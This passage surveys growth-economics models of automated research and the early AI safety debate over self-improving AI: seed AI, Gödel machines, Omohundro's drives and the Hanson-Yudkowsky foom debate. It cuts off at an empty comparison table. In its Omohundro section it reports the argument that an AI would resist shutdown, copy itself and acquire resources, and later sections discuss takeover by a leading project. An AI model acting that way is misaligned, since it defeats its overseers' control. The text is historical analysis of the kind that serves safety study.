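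He also tested what happens if customers insist on human service in some jobs. With a human share of 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. Growth slows but doesn't stop because, in the equation, enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of another.

### Automating research

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, dropped that convenient assumption and applied the theory of automation to research itself. Their idea production function, the equation for how fast new knowledge appears, is Jones's equation with the researchers divided into tasks:

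dA/dt = A^φ R

R = (∫ X_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

R is total research effort, X_i is the amount of work done on task i, and the integral adds up all the tasks. Only people can do a task until someone automates it, and after that capital can do it. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily more work on one task compensates for less on another. Economists express this as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). At an elasticity of 1, the tasks combine as the inputs do in Hanson's equation. Below 1, every task is essential, and the scarcest one limits the total.

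If capital can do all the tasks, people no longer limit research and R is simply the capital stock, K. Suppose that output is AK^α L^(1−α), with a constant human workforce L, and that people invest a fixed share of it. More knowledge then raises output, which pays for more machines, which find more knowledge. Growth accelerates to infinity within a finite time if

(1 − α)(1 − φ) < 1

The term 1 − φ reflects how fast ideas get harder to find, and 1 − α reflects how quickly the returns to extra capital fall. With the usual α of one-third, a singularity requires φ to be above −0.5, so it can happen even if ideas get somewhat harder to find. But if research effort has to grow three times as fast as technology to keep progress steady, φ is −2, and automating all research isn't enough. If machines can also replace people in ordinary production, α rises to 1 and the condition holds for any φ. In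 this model, a singularity may therefore depend as much on automating ordinary production as on automating research.

All of this changes if some research task resists automation. Suppose that research consists of 100 equally important tasks and that ρ = −1, an elasticity of one half. Let β now be the share of tasks that capital can do, and measure both people (S) and capital (K) so that 1 equals today's human research workforce. If each input is spread evenly over its tasks, the formula for R becomes

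R = 1/(β²/K + (1 − β)²/S)

People working alone achieve R = 1. With S = 1, adding capital gives these results:

| Tasks automated | K = 100 | K = 10,000 | K = 1,000,000 | Unlimited K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 90 of 100 | 55 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 99 of 100 | 101 | 5,050 | 9,903 | 10,000 |
| all 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | no limit |

If one research task in a hundred still needs people, infinite growth is impossible. Research effort could still rise to 10,000 times today's level, because everyone who used to do the other 99 tasks can move to the last one. The ceiling would be only 100 times today's level if work on one task could not compensate for another at all. A critic who says that bottlenecks will prevent an explosion therefore needs to specify how many tasks will remain and how well other work can compensate for them.

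A ceiling on R also means that growth surges and then slows, instead of accelerating forever. Suppose φ = 0, technology stands at 50, and human researchers add 1 a year, which is growth of 2%. If 90 tasks become automatic and capital is plentiful, researchers add 100 a year, so technology triples in the first year. After 50 years it has reached 5,050, and growth is back at 2%. Technology is then about fifty times as advanced as it would have been without automation. Steady exponential growth is possible if automation never finishes, for example if each year it automates 5% of the tasks that people still do.

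The economist William Baumol had described a similar effect in whole economies. As one sector becomes more productive, its products get cheaper, so sectors that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending. In the published version, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) concluded that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

### Looking for signs in the data

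William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for work on the economics of climate change, examined the opposite case in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). The paper's central question is how well information technology can substitute for other inputs. In one simulation, he set the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital at 1.25 and assumed that technology makes capital 10% more effective every year. Because the elasticity is above 1, cheap capital gradually replaces labour. The owners of capital receive a growing share of income, and growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

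Nordhaus tested six signs that should appear before a singularity arrives. Capital's share of income should be moving towards 100%, for example, and productivity growth should be rising, but it was slowing down. By Hanson's count in the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, four of the six signs pointed the wrong way. *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* summarizes Nordhaus's result as showing that a singularity is unlikely before 2100.

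Nordhaus's tests are good evidence that the economy was not gradually approaching a singularity when he made them, but weaker evidence about the future, because automation might not proceed gradually. Hanson compared the jobs that machines do best to an ocean that rises as machines improve. If many human jobs lie on a wide plateau, the water can rise for decades without much effect and then flood the whole plateau at once. In that case, Nordhaus's signs would appear very late.

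Roodman returned to the long historical record in 2020. A simple hyperbola gives a single date and leaves out chance, so he added random shocks whose effects carry forward. For instance, a plague leaves fewer people to have ideas, and a prosperous century leaves more. He simulated the future many times and got a range of dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047. His colleague Tom Davidson noted in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the same model gives a 50% chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

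### Did falling birth rates end the acceleration?

The obvious objection to the 2047 date is that growth stopped accelerating long ago. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) accepts that income per head in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years. Kremer's feedback required more output to lead to more people. Once people became rich enough, they had fewer children, so more output no longer produced more inventors.

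Davidson replied that the same theory explains why growth accelerated, why it stopped accelerating, and what could make it accelerate again. When research has diminishing returns, an exponentially growing population produces exponential economic growth, as in the twentieth century. Growth could accelerate again if higher output could once more increase the number of workers and researchers. AI might make this possible, because an economy can build more machines whenever they are worth their cost, whatever people decide about having children. Davidson asked whether this could lead to "explosive growth" by 2100, which he defined as world output growing by more than 30% a year. At 30%, the economy would double in about two years and eight months.

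The reply leaves an explosion possible but undermines Roodman's date for it. If the old feedback has stopped, a curve fitted to the centuries when it worked can't show when a new feedback will start. That depends on when machines can do the work of people, which can't be worked out from ancient population figures.

The theory also has to fit the modern record, and economists still disagree about what pattern of growth that record shows. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity grows by constant amounts instead of constant percentages. An economy whose productivity index rises from 100 by 2 points a year grows at 2% now, but at only 1% once the index reaches 200. Professional forecasts also fit this pattern better than they fit exponential growth.

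Additive growth doesn't rule out a singularity. If the number of researchers had been constant, equal yearly gains would mean that φ is zero, which is above the threshold of −0.5 for a singularity from automated research. But research workforces have grown a great deal. If keeping the yearly gains constant required over 41% more research effort each time productivity doubled, φ is below −0.5, and automating research alone would not be enough for a singularity. Machines would also have to take over much of the work of producing ordinary goods and services.

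## How did the early AI safety community describe a machine that improves itself?

The economists' equations treat intelligent machines as extra workers or researchers and don't describe how a machine might redesign itself. That question interested several people on the Extropians' email list, where Hanson and others debated Vinge's singularity in 1998. One of them, 17-year-old Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued there in 1996 that machines would soon design their own successors. The institute he helped found in 2000 became a centre of the early AI safety community.

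### The argument from doublings

In a message that Hanson answered in November 1996, Yudkowsky argued that more intelligent beings are better at inventing still more intelligent ones. He illustrated this with a series of ever shorter doublings in speed, in which designers who run on their own computers reach infinite speed within four years. Chalmers later called this a speed explosion.

The next day, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, announced an essay on the subject. It included an "Interim Meaning of Life": to get to the singularity as fast as possible. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes a version of "Staring into the Singularity" that gives 2021 as the year when computers would match the brain's raw processing power. The doublings would reach infinity four years later, in 2025.

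Hanson objected that computer power isn't the same as intelligence, and that Yudkowsky hadn't shown that speed would keep doubling every two years of the designers' own time. Yudkowsky had claimed that the process could overcome any rise in a task's difficulty. But suppose each doubling takes d times as much working time as the one before. After n doublings, the designers think 2^n times as fast, so the next doubling takes 2(d/2)^n calendar years. If d is below 2, all the doublings together take 4/(2 − d) years, which is four years for d = 1 and 40 years for d = 1.9. If d is 2, every doubling takes two years and growth is only exponential. If d is above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last. These figures assume that chip factories speed up along with the designers.

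Another member of the list, Eugene Leitl, denied that computer power was doubling every two years. He thought chipmaking was already close to its limits and that further progress would require nanotechnology. He was too pessimistic, since computer speeds were doubling in less than two years in the late 1990s.

Hanson's point about intelligence was harder to answer. In December 1996, Yudkowsky defined smartness by what a mind finds obvious, can see as obvious in retrospect, can invent and can comprehend. This definition fits the claim that people couldn't understand a superhuman mind, but it gives no quantity to use in a growth equation. He later stopped emphasizing hardware, and he writes on his website that the kind of singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law".

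### Bostrom's case for superintelligence by 2033

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more cautious argument, and Hanson, Finney and Sandberg commented on an early version of it. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom didn't count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, because they are not single intellects and do many things worse than one person does.

Bostrom used Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations a second as his lower estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. His upper estimate, 10^17, came from counting the signals passing between all the neurons. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. If that speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024.

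For the software, he proposed copying the brain's learning rules, and guessed that neuroscientists would understand them well enough by about 2012. He thought there might be only a few such rules, because one part of the cortex can learn the work of another. For instance, the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets became sensitive to visual features when experimenters rerouted visual signals to it.

Bostrom expected AIs to help build better AIs once they reached the human level. He added that faster hardware would speed up their thinking even if nobody improved the software, and that one AI's skills could be copied into others, without the years of training that each human expert needs.

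The hardware arrived on time, with IBM's Blue Gene/L reaching 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second in 2005, but Bostrom reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he explained that he had only meant to set out the case for superintelligence by 2033, which he thought was less than 50% likely. The feedback loop he described would start only after somebody had built a human-level AI, so it couldn't help produce the software needed to build one.

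### An institute to hasten the singularity

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) called for a "seed AI", a system that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself to become more intelligent, then use that added intelligence to redesign itself again. He set a deadline of 2010, and preferably 2005, because he feared that a war fought with nanotechnology would destroy humanity unless a superhuman intelligence arrived first to prevent it.

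Under the plan, volunteers would develop the core of the AI as open-source software. Companies would use early versions to help programmers find errors and write cheaper, more reliable code, and the profits would attract an industry that kept improving the system. A nonprofit institute would pay to run the final stage on rented supercomputers. Yudkowsky thought programs were the natural subject for an AI. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter, because people have a visual cortex but no "codic cortex" for code.

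In May 2000, Yudkowsky told the Extropians in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived" (Yudkowsky, 2000). The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded in July. By then he believed that a seed AI might need fewer resources than he had thought, so the institute replaced the plan for an industry with one for a small private team.

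### How a seed AI would work

Yudkowsky explained the design in "General Intelligence and Seed AI" (2001) and in a paper he wrote the following year, *Levels of organization in general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2007). The paper divides a mind into five levels: code, sensory modalities such as vision, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. People can improve their deliberation by learning better methods, and scientific discoveries help them make further discoveries. But nobody has rewritten the brain itself, which is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago. A seed AI could change every level, including the code at the bottom, in a repeating cycle:

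1. The system reads its own code and works out what each part contributes to its thinking.
2. It designs a change, such as a better way to form concepts, and checks what the change would do.
3. It installs the change.
4. It studies its code again and finds improvements that it couldn't have found before.

Yudkowsky discussed the example of an optimizing compiler in the 2008 posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and an optimizing compiler looks for instructions that do the same job faster. If engineers run it on its own code, they get a faster compiler. But the new compiler applies the same optimizations as the old one, so running it on the same code again produces an identical copy. The gains stop after one round because the compiler has become faster but no better at finding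 improvements.

A seed AI has to do better than the compiler, but an explosion also requires each improvement to lead, on average, to more than one further improvement. The five levels don't determine whether a system would meet that condition.

The plan also assumed that people would design the mind's code and that the machine could understand it. In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) wanted the developers to get the parts working separately, then together in a single "choreographed" thought whose every step they had planned. Reading such code is useful because somebody chose each part for a purpose. In a large neural network, most of the ability is in learned numbers, and the program that runs the network reveals little about how it reaches an answer. Such a system could still write a better training program for its successor, but it might need an expensive training run to find out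 whether the change worked.

Yudkowsky also expected good design to matter more than hardware. In the 1999 plan, he rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of computing power would be enough. He thought a couple of dozen people could probably finish the work, given unlimited time. Bostrom's guess that the brain uses only a few learning rules was closer to how AI later advanced, although he doubted that backpropagation, the method developers went on to use, would work for large networks.

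Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, noted that the idea of a self-improving program had been on the agenda of the 1956 Dartmouth meeting and that attempts to build one had failed consistently for half a century. Critics called the hope of indefinite self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". Yudkowsky's best existing example of a seed AI was Lenat's Eurisko, which had done well at game-playing and chip design, but Solomonoff had cited it as a failed attempt at self-improvement. These failures count more against a seed AI than against Good's or Bostrom's argument, since a seed AI is supposed to begin improving itself while still less capable than its programmers.

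In July 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that many of his opinions had changed since the 2002 paper. He still considered the paper a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved, which is a much smaller claim than having a theory for building an AI.

### From speed to safety

In the 1999 plan, nanotechnology was the main danger and AI was the protection against it. The seed AI would improve itself until it could "decide what to do next", so the plan relied on the machine's judgement. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated the machine's goals as a problem that its designers had to solve, and thought the future of humanity depended on whether they succeeded.

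Self-improvement made this problem harder. A designer might rely on an AI's limited abilities or false beliefs to keep it under control, but neither would last if the system became far more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky therefore advised designers to assume that they couldn't restrain an AI by force. They would have to give it benevolent goals that it would keep while it rewrote itself. The institute now wanted AI to be safe as well as early, but it wasn't trying to slow AI down. The book rated regulation and relinquishment as harmful policies.

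Yudkowsky considered the objection that an AI asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, might turn the solar system into computers, killing everyone. He replied that everyone who hears this story recognises the result as unfriendly. If designers could build an AI that fully understood how people make such judgements, they might not have to accept any compromise. But an AI could understand that people would object and still carry on, unless that understanding also governed its choices.

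Yudkowsky also wanted an ideal Friendly AI to do the right thing even if all its programmers had been wrong about what that was. This is hard to combine with goals that survive rewriting, because a machine that preserves its goals exactly also preserves its programmers' mistakes. If it can revise its goals, it needs some standard for telling a correction from a corruption. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed using what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. That did not solve the technical problem of keeping goals stable through rewriting. Edge's short biography, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, describes him as still looking for a theory of agents that "retain stable preferences while rewriting their source code".

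### Proof before every change

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber required a mathematical proof instead of relying on the machine's judgement. His 2003 paper *Gödel Machines* describes a system that starts with an ordinary problem-solving method and a program that searches for proofs. Axioms describe its hardware, its complete initial code and its utility function, which measures how well it is doing. The system may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that the change is useful.

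A change counts as useful only if the machine can prove that making it now has higher expected utility than continuing to search for a different one. Because this comparison already includes the chance of finding something better later, Schmidhuber could call each rewrite globally optimal. The machine also has a clear rule for keeping its goals, since it evaluates every change with its current utility function.

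But the machine is optimal only relative to its axioms and what it can prove from them. It might prove that a faster sorting routine always gives the same results as the old one. Whether a new way of recognising faces will work better depends on what the world looks like, so a proof would need axioms that describe the world accurately. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber argued that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans won't find one either. This is true of rewrites that can be proved useful, but engineers constantly make useful changes that they have tested and never proved.

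The machine also has to find its first proof. Theorems about the best possible order of complexity describe how running time grows as problems get larger, but they leave out constant factors, which may be enormous. Schmidhuber answered that the machine could remove such slowdowns itself if it could prove the benefit. Until it finds that proof, it has to search at its original speed, which might take longer than anyone can wait.

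### Where self-improvement leads

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro asked what self-improving systems would have in common, however they worked. In an abstract for a Stanford talk listed on Upcoming, he predicted that they would have detailed models of their own designs and would eventually improve everything from their programs to their hardware. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), a paper based on his talk at that year's Singularity Summit, Omohundro argued that they would all converge on the rational agent of von Neumann's economic theory, which chooses whatever gives it the highest expected utility.

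Omohundro expected a self-improving system to make its preferences consistent, because inconsistent preferences can lose it money. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each exchange it prefers. After three exchanges, it has what it started with and three dollars less. That money would have helped it reach almost any goal, so a system that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove the inconsistency.

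In "The Basic AI Drives", Omohundro (2008) argued that without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would need to program these behaviours, because a robot whose goal is to win at chess will win fewer games if someone turns it off or changes its goal, and more if it has extra computers. By this argument, a harmful machine would also develop the stable goals that Yudkowsky hoped to build into a benevolent one.

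Omohundro's theory describes where self-improvement would lead, but not how a system could begin improving itself or how long the process would take. Checking every preference for consistency takes computing power, and some repairs would use more resources than they save, so a real system might stop well short of perfect rationality. His chess example also assumes an unusual player. Deep Blue compared chess positions and had no representation of its own power switch, so it couldn't have planned to protect it. A machine that improves itself in the way Omohundro described would need a model of its own hardware, and such a model is one of the things it would need to plan to protect its switch.

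## What did Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about in 2008?

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared, how fast a machine could improve itself and whether one project could get far ahead of all the others. They had already exchanged posts on the subject in June. Carl Shulman, who also wrote about the future of AI, and the economist James Miller contributed guest posts.

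Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented effects, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working on making it friendly. Hanson thought they disagreed most about how likely it was that one hand-coded AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the probability below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Yudkowsky called such a surge "foom".

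### A company whose tools improve its tools

Hanson opened the debate on 12 November with "Fund UberTool?", a post about an imaginary company. People use tools to make better tools, so tools can improve one another in a cycle. UberTool Corp claims to have found an especially good set of tools for this. It plans to keep the improvements to itself and use them only to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. By his count, at most three such bursts of mutual improvement in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

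Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people should use computers to build better tools for thinking, including better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and shared editing on a screen. Engelbart saw earlier than almost anyone how powerful computers would become, and he led a skilled team devoted to improving its own tools. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson thought that even seeing today's software would have helped Engelbart little, because useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AIs to take over the world if nobody should have expected Engelbart to do so.

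Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools improved the wrong part of the work. A word processor might seem likely to make a writer 20% more productive, but most of the labour is in thinking of good sentences. If only a tenth of the expected saving is real, the gain is 2%. Engelbart's team also depended on everyone else's chips, electricity and research. If a group makes only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own productivity speeds up its progress by just 0.5%. Yudkowsky thought the result would have been different if the mouse had raised its user's IQ by one point with every click.

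This explains well why Engelbart failed. It also shows that, to succeed, an AI would have to take over nearly all the work that leads to a better AI, including the parts that people do without knowing how they do them. The economists' models of automated research imply a similar condition, because a few tasks that still need people can limit the whole process.

### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden rise

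Yudkowsky based his argument on the idea of an optimization process, which is anything that reliably finds rare, good designs among a vast number of bad ones. Natural selection is one such process, and human thought is another. He distinguished the process from its products:

1. Natural selection designs animals, but the animals hardly ever change how natural selection works. Sexual reproduction was a rare exception, because it let selection combine genes from two parents.
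2. People design machines and theories, and some of these, such as writing and science, help them think. But the brain that does the thinking has stayed much the same.
3. In both cases, a process of roughly constant power turns out products at an accelerating rate, because one good design makes others easier to find.
4. A seed AI could change the process itself, so every improvement in its designs could make it a better designer.

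Yudkowsky compared the first three steps to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow at constant speed, so that distance grows linearly with time. If the speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered, distance grows exponentially. He wanted to make the same change to the history of science, which had already been accelerating, by "folding" its curve back on itself.

He named five things that could make such progress jump:

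- cascades, in which one advance opens the way to a different one, as farming led to trade, debt records and then writing
- cycles, in which the same kind of step feeds itself again and again
- insight, which makes a whole class of problems easier, as calculus did
- recursion, in which a system improves the means by which it improves
- "magic", his name for methods that a less intelligent observer could not have thought of

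Yudkowsky's example of a cycle was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from layers of graphite and uranium under a stand at the University of Chicago's football stadium. Whether the reaction would sustain itself depended on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December 1942, with the 57th layer in place, he had the last control rod pulled out in stages. After each stage, the radiation rose and levelled off, until k reached 1.0006 and it kept rising. The neutron intensity then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold. At a k of 0.9994, the radiation from an almost identical pile would have levelled off.

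Yudkowsky applied the same measure to software. He allowed that an optimizing compiler might gain from optimizing its own code more than once if it normally runs out of time before it finds every improvement. If k is 0.2 and the first round makes the compiler 20% faster, it can search further, so the second round brings the total gain to 24%, the third to 24.8%, and the total approaches 25%. Lenat's Eurisko came closer to real recursion. It had rules of thumb for solving problems and rules for inventing new rules, and it could apply these to themselves, turning "investigate extreme cases" into "investigate cases close to extremes". It won the championship of the war game *Traveller* without having played a human before. But it ran out of useful changes even though Lenat helped it discard bad rules. Yudkowsky concluded that its k was also too low, because it altered its rules blindly or by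 simple recipes.

From this Yudkowsky inferred that an AI's progress would be either "flat" or "FOOM", with only a narrow range in which it could rise smoothly. Hanson had tried to summarize Yudkowsky's argument as the claim that a computer could go in a few days from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

But k alone doesn't determine how fast growth is. The reaction in the Chicago pile grew exponentially at a modest rate, and its operators easily shut it down. An economy that reinvests its output also has a k above 1, yet it may take decades to double, because building a factory and earning back its cost takes years. A sudden rise also requires short cycles, which Yudkowsky expected because an AI would run at the speed of transistors and make many of its improvements in software. He granted the point in a comment: "Any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable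 from an investment opportunity." Hanson replied that most fooms might then be slow, and that anyone who expected a fast one needed an argument for that case.

Yudkowsky also considered the objection that each equal step in intelligence might take exponentially more work than the last. He replied that natural selection had applied roughly constant pressure to the ancestors of humans and didn't seem to have needed exponentially more time for each step. This is some evidence that progress doesn't become prohibitively hard just below the human level, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens above it. Nobody had a scale for measuring whether those evolutionary steps were equal. Yudkowsky called the argument analogical and good only for qualitative predictions.

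### Why one project might leave the others behind

Yudkowsky expected a takeoff to be local as well as fast, because a system becomes harder for rivals to catch up with as it takes over more of its own supply chain. A firm with better software still has to buy chips and wait for other people's discoveries. A machine that could build its own parts and do its own research would get the full benefit of every improvement immediately.

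He illustrated this with whole brain emulations and nanotechnology, meaning machines that build products atom by atom. He thought nanotechnology alone might develop smoothly, because a factory could make 25% of its own parts, then 50%, then 90%, while other countries stayed close behind. In his scenario, such factories already exist when one country gets working emulated researchers a day before the others. On the computers of that world, the emulations might run 10,000 times as fast as people, and so do more than a year of work in the first hour. If they use that work to reach 100,000 times human speed, they do more than eleven years of work in the second hour. A one-day lead, which would hardly matter in an ordinary industry, could therefore be decisive.

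Yudkowsky didn't expect this particular future, and he admitted that it depends on the order of events. If emulations arrived while computers were still slow, the first ones might run at a hundredth of human speed and give nobody a sudden advantage. The length of a lead therefore matters less than how much the leader can do during it, which depends on how much unused computing power is available.

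Yudkowsky expected wider gaps between AI projects than Hanson did. He thought insight would play a larger part, and that AIs built on different principles would have trouble using one another's improvements. People couldn't use those improvements at all, since nobody can install a better learning method in a human brain. He thought that even if all the AIs traded with each other and advanced together, they could still leave humanity behind.

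### Hanson's case for shared progress

Hanson treated the size of a leader's advantage as an ordinary question about competition. In a post of 16 November he listed factors that affect how much better the best competitor is than the rest. He argued that the gap is wide if success depends on a few crucial choices, if early winners gain resources that help them win again, or if laws keep rivals from copying. It is narrow if success depends on many small choices, if competitors buy from one another, and if information leaks. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next effort.

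Hanson then compared how far the winners pulled ahead in the great changes of the past. Early life seems to have eliminated every rival form, and humans gained an enormous lead over chimpanzees. In both cases the losers couldn't copy the winners, because useful genes can't cross between species. The first farmers and the first industrialists gained a much smaller lead over their neighbours, who could imitate them, hire them or buy from them. Britain dominated much of the world for a time, but industry spread. Hanson expected AI projects to be more like rival manufacturers than rival species.

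Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from chimpanzees. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their genetic material and separated only a few million years ago, so a fairly small change in brain design must have made a very large difference. This supports the view that architecture, the basic design of a mind, matters most. If he was right, one team might find the missing piece of the architecture and get far ahead of the others.

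Hanson put more weight on content, the many particular things that a capable system has to know. He thought that a few insights help everywhere, but a great many help only with narrow problems. A machine that needs a great deal of content can't get it by rewriting its code, and would do better to trade for what others have collected. After Eurisko, Lenat had moved on to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which makes sense if programs like Eurisko fail mainly because they know too little. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky dismissed Cyc without saying why Lenat's own explanation of Eurisko's failure was wrong, and Yudkowsky replied with a list of his earlier essays.

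The comparison with chimpanzees fits both views. A better brain was necessary for everything that followed, as Yudkowsky said. But people with brains much like ours lived as foragers for tens of thousands of years, and most of their later advantage came from knowledge they accumulated and passed on. An AI might go through the same two stages, first a change of architecture and then the accumulation of content. The speed of takeoff depends on how long the second stage would take a machine that can already read what people have written.

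Hanson also argued, in a 1999 essay that he partly reposted, that futurists are biased toward imagining self-sufficient things, such as space colonies that need nothing from Earth or factories that make everything on the spot, because human instincts come from small tribes that had to provide for themselves. Small isolated groups have become more capable over time, but connected ones have become more capable still. This is a fair warning about the habit, but it doesn't prove that a particular machine would need the rest of the world. Yudkowsky pointed out that computers already do most of their work on their own general-purpose processors, although they could easily send tasks to distant specialized machines.

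### What if emulations come first?

Hanson thought brain emulation would probably arrive before hand-coded AI. He projected two to six decades for emulation, while most older AI researchers thought direct coding was many decades from success. In the race he imagined, dozens of groups would try once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, and most would fail within a decade. When one succeeded, money would pour into the others, and since there are probably only a few ways to emulate a brain, the leader would be no more than about a year ahead. The first emulations would be very expensive. Engineers would cut the cost by several factors of ten fairly easily, but further cuts would be increasingly difficult. Some project would begin selling emulations as soon as they cost less than human workers, because the income would be irresistible.

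Shulman objected that this is the moment when the leader no longer needs anyone else. Once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, only hardware limits further research. He described the process with three quantities. Let s be the researcher-years spent so far on improving emulations, h the amount of hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

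ds/dt = h × e

where e depends on s, because research makes emulations more efficient. Shulman argued that steady doubling would require a very particular relation between e and s, and that ten times as much hardware would turn it into an explosion.

The equation supports only part of this. With h constant, ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times as fast, but the curve keeps its shape. For any amount of hardware, growth is exponential if e is proportional to s, hyperbolic if e is proportional to a higher power of s, and slower than exponential if e rises more slowly than s. The explosion therefore depends on the returns to research, and hardware determines how soon people would notice. Hardware could still change the timing dramatically. Suppose that 5,000 people worked for ten years to produce the first cheap emulation, a total of 50,000 researcher-years. Ten million emulations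 running at human speed would match that total in less than two days if they could divide the work without waiting for one another.

Hanson called Shulman's reasoning a basic economic confusion. He argued that cheap emulations would make their owner rich, but that anyone with money can pay for research. Yudkowsky replied that the leader would get its researchers at wholesale prices. Hanson answered that using them would still carry an opportunity cost. If an emulated engineer costs $10 a day to run and rents for $300 a day, an owner who keeps the engineer for its own research gives up $300 of rent each day. A rival would pay the same $300 to hire the engineer, so the owner has no advantage. Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed.

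This is right if the emulations are for rent, but Shulman was describing a leader that kept them all for a while because selling them might reveal the design. Its rivals would then have only human researchers, at any price. So Hanson and Shulman disagreed about whether a leader would keep its emulations to itself. Hanson thought the money from selling or renting them out would be too tempting, while Shulman thought a monopoly would be worth even more. Hanson ended the exchange by asking Shulman to state his main argument briefly, because each of Hanson's replies had drawn a longer one from Shulman.

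Shulman also expected governments to step in. He wrote that no American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands, and that a state with loyal emulations could disarm everyone else. Miller foresaw a race in which each country would take large safety risks, even though both would prefer to go slowly.

In "Total Tech Wars", posted on 29 November, Hanson answered that such predictions can be self-fulfilling. Any new technology looks like a war to people who believe their rivals will use it to destroy them. If they expect the rivals to trade instead, they can trade too. Yudkowsky divided the possibilities into three. Progress might be so smooth that nobody can take over, even without sharing. It might be steep enough that one party wins unless the others share. Or it might contain cliffs, where a single discovery lets its owner take over no matter what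 anyone shared before. Expectations matter only in the second case. He thought nanotechnology probably belonged there and AI in the third. Hanson replied that this claim needed an argument, and he was right that the classification doesn't supply one. But it does show that the two would have to settle whether AI research has such cliffs.

### Which evidence counts?

Hanson relied on the growth modes he had fitted to economic history, with their rare, sudden changes of speed. He put the chance that this pattern would not roughly continue at between a quarter and a half. Yudkowsky objected to extending these curves for the same reason he objected to extending Moore's law past the arrival of faster minds. If engineers thought a million times faster, he argued, progress ought to speed up whatever the old curve implied, and he would be "downright indignant" if it didn't. For something really new,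 he preferred to reason from causes and accept only loose conclusions. Hanson answered that all reasoning leaves out some details, and that thousands of researchers had tested the concepts of growth economics for decades, while hardly anyone else had used the concepts Yudkowsky had worked out for himself.

In June, Hanson had tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against the past. If changes to the process of optimization matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth rates far more than anything since, and writing and science should account for the next largest jumps. But growth rates seem to have risen by similar factors with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help grow crops. Hanson guessed that industry came more from networks of specialists than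 from the scientific way of thinking, which had appeared many times before.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant to predict economic growth. A wolf that uses 10% more energy to hunt 20% better may be a better design, but once it replaces the older kind, the same prey will feed fewer wolves. The number of wolves, or of people, can therefore be a poor measure of how fast designs improve. He also agreed that an ordinary invention could have a huge effect if it opened up many others. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a change to the process to cause the next acceleration if such changes had not caused the past ones.

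Yudkowsky's defence works, but it weakens the case for his own theory. If the historical record is too indirect to refute the theory, it is also too indirect to support it, and the theory then depends on how plausible the causal story sounds. Hanson relies on the historical record, but his series covers only three or four events. The human brain didn't change during the two he knew best, farming and industry, so the series can't show what would happen if the designer itself improved.

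Neither man drew up a list of forecasts, but their positions imply different things that an observer would have seen as AI advanced.

| Point of dispute | If Yudkowsky was right | If Hanson was right |
|---|---|---|
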